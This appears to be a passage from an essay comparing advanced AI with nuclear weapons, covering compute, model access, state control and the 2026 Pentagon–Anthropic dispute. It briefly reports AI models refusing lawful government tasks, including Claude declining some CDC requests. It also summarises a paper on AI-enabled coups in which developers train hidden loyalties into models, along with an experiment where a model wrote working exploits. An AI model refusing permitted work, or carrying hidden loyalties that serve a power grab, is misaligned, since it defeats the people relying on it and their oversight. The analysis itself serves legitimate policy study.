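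In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2025) describe the strategic value of nuclear weapons as binary, since even one old, crude bomb puts a country in a different position from a country with none. They say the value of AI rises gradually with its performance, though they allow that superintelligence, which they consider an unproven concept, might be an exception.

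The record of nuclear threats suggests that a state's first bomb helps it greatly in deterring adversaries but much less in compelling them to change their behavior. AI has no obvious equivalent of that first bomb so far. It is also unclear how much AI will change fighting, and the RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* describes research on the question as still in its early stages.

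How decisive a technology is also depends on who else has it. In Horowitz's example, the machine gun helped attackers when only one side had it. In the First World War, both sides had machine guns and barbed wire, which led to years of stalemate in the trenches. The United States likewise used the bomb only while no other country had one.

The same could happen with AI persuasion. A campaign with the only persuasive model might win a close election, but if both campaigns have one, their efforts may largely cancel out. Much of the advantage could then pass to the companies that supply the models.

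A technology with many uses can become decisive over time. Horowitz notes that countries cannot keep military superiority for long without an economy to support it, and cites the decline of the Ottoman Empire and imperial China. Electricity did not win the Second World War, but the same technology that lit people's homes ran American factories and supplied the enormous amounts of power needed to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, the war's most decisive weapon.

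AI could matter in the same indirect way, in which case the first country to build the best model would not necessarily gain the most from it. According to another RAND analysis, a country that loses the race to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it is better at withstanding the disruption from AI. This assumes that the losing country has time to recover, which Hendrycks and Khoja doubt.

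## Who can hold nuclear weapons, and who can hold advanced AI?

Two months after Hiroshima, the novelist George Orwell complained in *You and the Atom Bomb* that newspapers were printing diagrams of protons and neutrons while hardly anyone asked how difficult the bomb was to make. He thought its political effects would depend on the answer. He argued that an age tends towards despotism when its dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple.

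Orwell's best example is the musket. Workshops almost anywhere could make one, and he credited it with the success of the American and French revolutions. The breech-loading rifle was more complex, but scores of countries produced it and it was easy to smuggle, so Boers and Abyssinians could still fight for their independence. After that, he thought, every advance in weapons favoured the state over the individual and the industrial country over the poor one. He counted five states able to wage war on a grand scale in 1939 and three in 1945.

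Orwell thought that if the atomic bomb had been as cheap as a bicycle or an alarm clock, it might have ended the centralised police state, though he feared it might also have brought back barbarism. Because the bomb took an enormous industrial effort to build, he expected two or three super-states to own it, avoid using it on one another and dominate everybody else.

Orwell was right about the cost and, so far, about the restraint, but less right about the domination. France tested its first bomb in the Algerian desert in 1960 and had to give up Algeria two years later, after a war against rebels with much simpler weapons. Orwell's rule is a better guide to who can hold a weapon than to who will dominate, but his question about difficulty is worth asking about both the bomb and AI.

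### Why the bomb is hard to get

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The usual materials are highly enriched uranium and plutonium, neither of which can be mined. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains the reaction, so a country has to concentrate that isotope, typically in large plants of gas centrifuges. Plutonium forms inside a reactor, and workers have to separate it chemically from intensely radioactive spent fuel.

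The main evidence that design is the smaller obstacle comes from the Nth Country Experiment, a secret American project described in records published by the National Security Archive (2025), a research organisation in Washington. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb from published sources alone. Robert Selden joined them a year later, and Pipkorn left in 1966. They could communicate with their oversight committee only in writing, so that nobody's facial expression would give them a hint. After about three years they had a design for a plutonium bomb. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer at Livermore, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang".

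In *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012), the historian Alex Wellerstein doubts that the story proves much. Censors removed nearly all of the laboratory's evaluation from the released report, and the surviving fragments suggest that the physicists were too confident about the size of the explosion. He found no evidence in the report that anyone except the designers expected the bomb to work.

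The records released in 2025 weaken this objection. In later briefings to officials, Frank called the experiment a success, and a State Department notice described the design as workable. But Frank had edited the project's report, so he was not a neutral judge, and the technical evaluation is still secret. He also doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same. Livermore's three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and Frank thought practical understanding was much harder to pass on than blueprints.

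Even with a perfect design, the imaginary country would have needed plutonium to build a bomb, which the project estimated to be the main expense. The reactor and processing plants would cost $60 million, or very roughly $600 million today, plus $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff. A real programme would probably cost much more.

### Who has nuclear weapons

Nine states have nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate their arsenals as of January 2026, including retired warheads that nobody has yet dismantled:

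| State | First test | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1949 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1945 | 5,042 |
| China | 1964 | 620 |
| France | 1960 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 225 |
| India | 1974 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 170 |
| Israel | Not known | 90 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 60 |

Russia and the United States own almost 86 per cent of the warheads and, by the same chapter's estimates, hold more than 90 per cent of the world's highly enriched uranium.

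Nine countries have nuclear weapons. That is more than the three or four that Orwell thought capable of building a bomb, but far fewer than the 15 or 20 that President Kennedy warned in 1963 might have them by the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 helped limit their spread. It recognizes the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China as nuclear powers and commits them to work towards disarmament. The other members promise not to acquire the weapons, and they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

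The treaty is under strain. In May 2026 its members ended their third review conference in a row without agreeing on a final document, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, blames the nuclear powers for abandoning disarmament. However, no country has left the treaty since North Korea, and a country can have reasons besides the treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, such as American protection.

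Japan shows how much having nuclear weapons depends on a country's choice. It owns 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium, and the 8.6 tonnes held in Japan would be enough for many hundreds of bombs. Inspectors monitor the plutonium, and Japan has not built any nuclear weapons.

Iran's case shows that inspections can measure a country's nuclear material but can't guarantee that inspectors will keep track of it. In May 2025 the IAEA could report that Iran had 408.6 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that June and again in early 2026. The bombing damaged the programme, but inspectors lost track of the uranium, which Kristensen and Korda's chapter listed as unsafeguarded by March 2026.

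No private body is known to have had a nuclear weapon. Companies do enrich uranium. Urenco, for example, does so in Germany, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States, but for reactor fuel and under government licence. A group without a state behind it would have to steal fissile material or build plants that are very hard to hide. Selden later said that terrorists could make a bomb if they had a lot of resources and technical skill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists and was interested in nuclear weapons in the early 1990s, but it used nerve gas instead.

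### Training a leading model

"Having" advanced AI can mean at least four things: being able to train a leading model, having a copy of one, renting access to one, and being able to cut off other people's access. Different people and organisations hold AI in each of these ways.

Training is the most exclusive way to hold advanced AI. It requires compute, the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s (an Nvidia chip from 2022), Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. These estimates are very uncertain, and DeepMind may well have had more than OpenAI.

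OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. The whole Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or between $30 billion and $40 billion in today's money. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because OpenAI's budget also pays for answering users' questions, which took about half of its compute in 2025. The budget also covers more than the price of one model, since OpenAI used most of its research compute in 2024 for experiments rather than final training runs. But to pay only for the final run, a company would have to know the results of those experiments in advance.

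Very few companies own this much hardware. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone had about a quarter, and all Chinese companies together had just over 5 per cent (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the compute they use from cloud companies, and Anthropic rents much of its compute from Google, a competitor.

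National shares depend on the method of counting. The 5 per cent figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates, mainly from customs records, that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, adds smuggled chips and rented Western data centres and estimates China's total at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. That is more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025, but China's companies have to share it.

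### Having a copy

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Some developers publish the weights, and anyone can then download and run these "open-weight" models. Even a very large one fits on a portable hard drive.

Open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer. On an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI found that they had lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. The lag varies by skill, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, so the private results are probably the better guide. All these figures leave out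 the stronger closed models that the leading companies have not released.

A model that is half a year old can still write working cyberattacks. Firefox's developers publish security fixes before the corrected version of the browser reaches users. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported an experiment in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, used that gap to turn the fixes for six releases into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each. Orwell wrote that a simple weapon "gives claws to the weak" as long as there is no answer to it. Here the answer would be to ship the fixes sooner, which AI may also make easier.

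Somebody can also steal a copy of a model. In 2023 Meta gave selected researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about two weeks somebody had posted them publicly online. Companies now guard their best models more closely.

Someone who steals an AI model by copying it can make many more copies, and the owner, who still has the original, may never notice. Stealing a warhead gives the thief only one weapon and deprives the owner of it.

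### Renting access

Most people who use a leading AI model rent it, either by subscribing to a service or by paying for each request. They get nearly all of the model's abilities, but the company can raise the price, refuse certain requests or close their accounts.

The closest nuclear equivalent is the United States' practice of keeping about 100 to 120 bombs at air bases in allied countries, including Belgium, Germany and Italy. Allied pilots could deliver some of them in a war. But the bombs stay in American custody, so an ally shares in deterrence without being able to decide on its own to use them. A subscriber to an AI service, by contrast, can use the model hundreds of times a day for anything the company allows.

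Customers can also rent the chips themselves. According to Epoch AI's study of smuggling, American export controls restrict shipments of advanced chips to China but generally let Chinese companies use chips in data centres elsewhere, with some restrictions. A Chinese developer may therefore be able to train a model on hardware that it could not legally import.

### Cutting others off

Chips are the first point at which people can be cut off from advanced AI, because so few companies can make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main domestic supplier, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. One reason, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, is that American controls on chipmaking equipment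 make it more expensive for China to produce chips in large numbers.

In January 2025 the American government announced a cap on AI chip imports for most countries, including Switzerland and Saudi Arabia. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) calculates that each country could have imported the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027. The next administration withdrew the rule within months. According to IFP, a think tank in Washington, a later rule requires companies that want to sell chips to China to certify that the sale will not reduce the supply for American customers. This treats chips as a scarce good that Americans should get first, whereas governments don't usually talk about weapons material that way.

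Smugglers have found ways around the controls. In one case described by CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, a smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, or about a third of China's total. The top of that range is more than five times the bottom, whereas inspectors reported Iran's enriched uranium to a tenth of a kilogram while they had access to the country.

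Companies can also cut people off from models, but only those they rent out. A Chinese company can close a foreign customer's account, but it can't stop someone who has downloaded the weights from using them. If China stopped its developers from publishing new models, people elsewhere could keep using the old ones, which would slowly fall behind.

### A country, a company and a person

Suppose a single programmer, a large car manufacturer and a country with an economy of $500 billion a year each want a nuclear bomb, a leading AI model and an open-weight model.

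The country could probably build a bomb if it accepted the consequences. It would need an enrichment or reprocessing plant and several years, and it would have to deceive the inspectors or be willing to leave the treaty. It would risk sanctions and, as the attacks on Iran show, possibly air strikes. Pakistan and North Korea built bombs with fewer resources.

A leading model might be harder to build. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 equals a tenth of the country's annual GDP. The country would also need another government's permission to buy the chips. Under the withdrawn American cap, it could have imported about 3 per cent of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. It might also have nowhere to put them, since only 32 countries host the kind of data centres that advanced AI needs, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*. Its realistic choices are to rent a leading model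 or download a slightly older one, both of which it can already do.

The car manufacturer cannot have a nuclear weapon, however rich it is, because nobody may legally sell it the material and no government would let it build the plants to make it. It could in principle train a leading AI model, since nothing reserves that for states and private companies built the existing ones, but it would have to spend more than most car companies earn, in a field where it has no experience. An open-weight model suits it well because it can adapt the model to its own designs without sending them to anyone.

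The programmer cannot get a bomb or train a leading AI model, but she can rent access to a leading model for a modest monthly fee. She can also run a smaller open-weight model at home. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best AI.

| | Nuclear bomb | Leading AI model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-sized country | Possible, over years and at great risk | Can rent one, very unlikely to train one | Yes |
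| Large firm | No | Can rent one, and a few firms can train one | Yes |
| Single person | No | Can rent one | Yes |

The table doesn't show the difference in scale. The programmer can run one copy of a model, the car company perhaps thousands, and Google millions. If advanced AI matters mainly because its owners can run vast numbers of agents at once, someone who can run only one copy holds very little of it.

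### Is compute like fissile material?

People who want governments to control AI sometimes compare advanced chips to enriched uranium. Both are physical objects that very few suppliers can make, and a developer needs chips to train a leading model just as a physicist needs fissile material to build a bomb. Ownership of both is also concentrated in similar places. The biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and construction on that scale is difficult to hide.

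Chips are harder to control than fissile material, though, because so many people have a legitimate use for them. Fissile material has few civilian users, so a government can ask each of them to account for every kilogram. But chips lose their value much faster. The United States stopped making highly enriched uranium in 1992 and still has hundreds of tonnes available for weapons. Epoch AI finds that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, so a stock of chips that looks large now will look small in a few years. A government can therefore keep a rival behind without stopping every shipment.

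The amount of compute needed to train advanced AI does not help a government keep a particular ability out of everyone else's hands, because developers keep finding ways to do the same work with less. Physics, by contrast, fixes the minimum amount of material for a bomb of a given design. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2026, scored far higher than the March 2023 version of GPT-4, with only a little more than a quarter of the training compute. Some of that saving may depend on learning from the outputs of larger models, in which case somebody still had to pay to train those first.

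The bigger problem for the comparison is that AI models can be copied. Each new bomb takes more fissile material, so whoever controls the material also controls the number of bombs. A developer has to train a model only once, and anyone who then has the weights can copy it. Compute limits only how many copies they can run and how fast.

Control of compute can therefore decide who reaches a new ability first and who can use it on the largest scale, but it probably cannot keep the ability exclusive for long. How much that matters depends on the use. Somebody attacking a hospital's neglected computers needs only a model that can get past the hospital's defences, while a six-month lead may matter a great deal between two states whose AI systems are fighting each other. The United States had a monopoly on the bomb for four years, and the Soviet Union needed spies, uranium mines and a large part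 of its scientific establishment to end it.

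## How far have states kept control of each technology?

In 1949 the United States lost its monopoly on nuclear weapons, which was exclusive control of a single technology. Political theorists usually mean something different by a state's monopoly. They have in mind Weber's 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, which defines the state by its successful claim to be the only source of legitimate force in a territory.

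Weber's definition concerns the right to use force, not the ownership of weapons. He added that other people and institutions may use force only as far as the state permits. Bouncers, boxers and householders who fight off burglars all have that permission. Americans own more guns than the country has people, but the United States keeps its monopoly of legitimate force as long as its courts decide which shootings were lawful.

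A state can also monopolise something that has little to do with force. Imperial China controlled the salt trade for much of its history because salt was a reliable source of revenue. Conversely, a state can let companies design and build military technology without losing its monopoly of legitimate force, as governments do with fighter aircraft.

A government's monopoly on nuclear weapons is hard to separate from its monopoly on legitimate force. If a company owned a nuclear bomb, no court could safely enforce a judgment against it. A government that wants to keep its monopoly on legitimate force therefore has good reason to keep every nuclear weapon on its territory out of private hands. It is much less clear that a government needs exclusive control of advanced AI for the same reason.

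### American control of the bomb

Within a year of Hiroshima, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which transferred the wartime bomb project from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The Commission owned all the fissile material in the country, and all the plants that produced it except research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb. In *Public Law 235* (1951), Congress restated the rule that nobody could possess or transfer the material without the Commission's authorisation.

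In the 1946 Act, Congress also made secret all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the restriction applies from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never seen a government document.

Control of information proved weaker than control of nuclear material. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop *The Progressive*, an American magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had worked it out from unclassified sources and interviews. A judge blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, and the article appeared.

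Private companies did much of the work from the beginning. During the war the chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Union Carbide ran a uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The companies hired the workers, solved the engineering problems and learned a lot about making bombs.

However, the government owned the sites and everything they produced. DuPont could not have sold plutonium to France, or withheld it because its directors objected to the army's choice of targets. It could only give up the job, as it did at Hanford in 1946, when General Electric took over.

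Congress rewrote the law in 1954, when the Eisenhower administration wanted a civilian nuclear industry. Companies could now own reactors under licence, but the government still owned the fuel and leased it to them. In 1964 Congress let companies own the fuel as well. The U.S. Code (2023) still provides for government control of this material "whether owned by the Government or others", a phrase Congress added that year.

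The American government gave up ownership of much of the country's nuclear material but still controlled it through licences and inspections. It never let companies own nuclear weapons. This history suggests that private ownership of AI does not by itself mean a state has lost control of it.

### Who can order a launch

The US government kept control of the bomb, but it still had to decide who within the government would control it. Under President Truman, the Atomic Energy Commission kept nearly all the weapons because officials feared that the military might use them too early. According to President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the military held almost the whole stockpile from Eisenhower's presidency onwards, but could not use it without the president's authority, which presidents could give directly or delegate.

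An American president can order a nuclear attack without asking Congress or the cabinet. The officers who receive the order check that it comes from the president. They are supposed to refuse an unlawful order, but they might have only minutes to think. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major who was training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him. Mann's example of a president who could destroy the world by launching missiles is therefore a fair description of the American rules.

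The political scientist Robert Dahl thought that nuclear weapons had damaged democracy well before any launch. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), he compared American nuclear policy to Plato's rule by guardians, in which a few supposedly wise people decide for everyone else. Americans had drifted into this arrangement without choosing it. Dahl argued that experts know more about missiles than other people do but have no special competence in moral questions, such as how many foreign civilians a country may threaten to kill. He suggested that panels of randomly chosen citizens study such questions and advise the government.

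Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar, went further in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014). She argued that the American constitution restrains war in two ways, because Congress has to declare it and large numbers of people have to be willing to fight it, and that a president with nuclear missiles can get around both restraints. She concluded that nuclear weapons are incompatible with the constitution and that the country should get rid of them. Herz and Deudney had asked whether states could still protect people from the bomb, whereas Dahl and Scarry worried about its effect on government at home.

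One reply is that the bomb can't be the main reason Congress lost control of war. Congress last declared war in 1942. Since then presidents have fought long wars in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq without a declaration, using conventional weapons and large numbers of soldiers. Mann's finding that a few rulers have nearly always made the decision to go to war also supports this reply.

This objection is weaker against Scarry's point about soldiers than against her point about Congress. Draft resistance and falling morale in the army helped push the United States out of Vietnam, but no comparable movement could form during a nuclear war that lasted an afternoon.

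Defenders of the present rules also say that presidential control keeps generals from starting a nuclear war on their own. That is a good reason not to let more people order a launch, but it is no argument against requiring a second person to agree. Dahl and Scarry are right that the bomb concentrated power, but it did so only over the decision to launch nuclear weapons, and the president still needs Congress for other decisions, such as passing a budget.

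### The Pentagon and Anthropic

No law gives the American government ownership of advanced AI. Private companies train the leading models, own the weights and set terms for their customers, including the armed forces. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disputed what those terms could be. This arrangement is the reverse of the one at Hanford, where the company worked on the government's property.

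The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the dispute began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time, and gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

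That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon demanded the right to use it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

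Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat Claude either as too dangerous for the military to use or as too important to do without.

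Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

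Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so Anthropic sued in both California and Washington. The California court suspended the measures before it that month. In April the Washington court declined to suspend the other designation because, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it thought the financial harm to one company mattered less than judges interfering with military procurement during an active conflict.

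The final rulings conflicted too. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The law at issue covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a national security system. The Pentagon had argued that Anthropic might have secret access to Claude, but later backed away from this claim. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot see the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivery.

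Lin also noted that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, wrote to Amodei the day after the designation that the two sides were "very close". She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, explains that the judges disagreed about whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intent. The majority held that it does not, and that the test was "what Anthropic does, not why". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had in mind deliberate subversion by deceptive means.

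The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. This could happen without hidden access, because a developer can train a model to refuse certain tasks. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix the problem.

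Lin's findings about access therefore do not fully answer Katsas. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each model before using it, and they could check for refusals then. Michael raised a different problem. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. No commander would want to make that call during a battle, although the limits were in the contract and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them.

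Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier of vital AI should not keep control over its lawful military uses. This argument supports removing Claude from military systems, which the Washington court allowed. It less clearly supports forbidding contractors to use Claude for unrelated work, which Lin blocked.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, and the petition was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the second law stands until the court acts.

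### The weaknesses in encryption

In a second episode, on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that researchers testing unreleased models at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Governments have long guarded the ability to find such weaknesses. The companies did not name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers.

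The companies had told the American government first and consulted it about what to disclose. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps to protect American ones, had called for a faster move to the new standards. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets before the government and the companies coordinated their statements.

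The companies said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They said they would move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned. They also argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

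Governments have sometimes been far ahead in this field. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, worked out public-key encryption in the early 1970s, before academics published the idea, and the agency kept their work secret until 1997. The NSA may also have known about some of the weaknesses that the two companies found. But this time the companies had made the discovery themselves, and the NSA could not keep it secret without their help.

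If the finding had concerned the design of nuclear weapons, it would have been "born secret", meaning classified from the moment it existed, and the companies would have needed government permission to share it even with their own uncleared employees. In this case, the companies themselves announced limits on access to their findings. They reported the findings and withheld the methods, which is much of what a government would want, but they kept some say over their own research. Nobody outside the talks knows what the government would have done if the companies had insisted on publishing.

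### China's way of directing companies

China's leading AI developers are mostly private companies too, but the government has more ways to direct them. Since 2023, companies offering chatbots to the Chinese public have had to register them and pass a security assessment. Large companies have Communist Party committees. A 2017 law requires organisations to support state intelligence work.

The Chinese government sometimes also takes a small stake in a company. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. Such holdings, often called golden shares, can give officials a say in a company's decisions at very little cost.

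China's authorities can also act quickly against a company that annoys them. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the payments company Ant Group, publicly criticised the country's financial regulators, and within two weeks they had stopped Ant's share sale, expected to be the largest in history. The regulators had real concerns about Ant's lending, as the Pentagon did about relying on Claude. But Ant could not realistically have asked a Chinese judge to rule that the government was punishing its founder for a speech.

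In Mann's terms, the Chinese government has more despotic power over its companies, because it needs to negotiate with them less. That power has not given it exclusive control of the technology. DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese developers, grew out of a hedge fund and has published its model weights for anyone to download.

### Can governments take over when they choose?

Some people conclude from the American episodes that companies now have an ability that states lack, so governments have become their customers and sometimes have to bargain with them. Others conclude that companies run AI only because governments allow it, and that a government that felt seriously threatened could take over.

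The government's behaviour towards Anthropic supports the first view. Weeks after the president banned the company's products, White House officials were discussing how to work with it on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills. According to news reports that Lin cited, the NSA had started using Mythos. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) describes an administration still divided over the company in September. The government would have had less reason to hesitate if it had an equally good model of its own.

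Historical precedent supports the second view. President Wilson took over the American railways in December 1917 and kept them until 1920. The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950, lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers', although courts have not settled whether the government could use it to make an AI company drop its usage restrictions. AI companies also depend on the state for permits, chip export licences and protection from foreign spies. They have no armed force, so they could not resist officers with a valid court order.

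But a president can't take over whenever he chooses. When Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court made him give them back within two months. Lin's ruling is a smaller example. A government with broad support in Congress could change the law, as it did for atomic energy in 1946, but the government already owned the bomb project then, and now it would have to take a profitable industry away from its shareholders.

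A takeover might also produce less than the government hoped. Officials could seize a company's data centres and model weights in a day, but the model would lead for only a few months before rivals trained better ones. To stay ahead, the government would need the researchers, who could resign or work without enthusiasm. The army managed this problem in the Manhattan Project by recruiting scientists who mostly wanted to beat Nazi Germany. It might find fewer volunteers for a project that began with the seizure of a company by force.

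Both views leave out most of the world, because only the American and Chinese governments have leading AI developers at home that they could seize. The British or Brazilian government can regulate how people use Claude or ChatGPT in its own country, but it cannot take over a company whose staff and main data centres are in the United States. Export controls make other countries more dependent, because they let one government decide what another country's companies can buy.

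The second view therefore better describes a showdown between one of those two governments and one of its own companies, provided that the courts or legislature let the government act. The first is more accurate in ordinary times, when the government regularly wants something from the company and would damage its own supply by using force. The Pentagon could drop Anthropic fairly easily because OpenAI and others were ready to replace it. A government that relied on only one developer would have to bargain harder.

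Neither the American nor the Chinese government has lost its monopoly of legitimate force to an AI company. Anthropic refused to supply a service on certain terms and then took its complaint to court, as an ordinary supplier might have done. However, the American government does not have the exclusive control over AI that it built over nuclear weapons, and even the Chinese government does not have such control over Chinese models.

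### Rulers who need fewer people

AI could also change how rulers relate to the people who work for them. Soldiers and officials can refuse orders, and their refusal has often stopped a ruler or a coup. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev. Officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance, and the coup collapsed within three days.

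In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this safeguard. They describe three ways in which a small group might use it to seize power:

- A ruler could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally.
- Developers could train hidden loyalties into systems that the government and army then adopt.
- A group with exclusive access to the best AI could use it for planning, persuasion and cyberattacks that nobody else could match.

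Their scenarios assume AI that can do most of the work people now do for governments and armies. Models in 2026 can do a lot of office work, but very little of what soldiers do in person.

Nuclear missiles already let a ruler do enormous harm with very little help. A two-person crew in an American launch centre is responsible for ten missiles, although a launch normally requires a second crew to cooperate. Even so few people have made a difference, as in 1983, when a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a computer warning of incoming American missiles was false. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi of China agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

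A dictator who could launch missiles alone would still need police and clerks to govern. In the 1980s, East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time employees and even more informers to watch a population of around 16 million. AI could do much of the listening and reading with a far smaller staff, which is one reason Anthropic's restriction on mass surveillance mattered.

If AI took over most of this work, a ruler could keep a modern state's infrastructural power while needing few people's consent to use it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear that AI would give a small group a great deal of both what Mann calls infrastructural power and what he calls despotic power.

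The most practical objection to Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's argument is that people still have to make the arrests. Software can identify a protester in a crowd, but police officers have to detain her until robots can do it reliably. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar would reply that they are writing about future systems, and that drones already do some of the killing in wars.

A ruler would also need the present army's cooperation to replace it with automated systems. Officers might refuse, as they have sometimes turned against rulers who built up rival guards. But the military could automate gradually, without anyone announcing a plan to replace the army. It could automate surveillance in one year and base security in another, each time to save money, and officers might not realize they were being replaced until late in the process.

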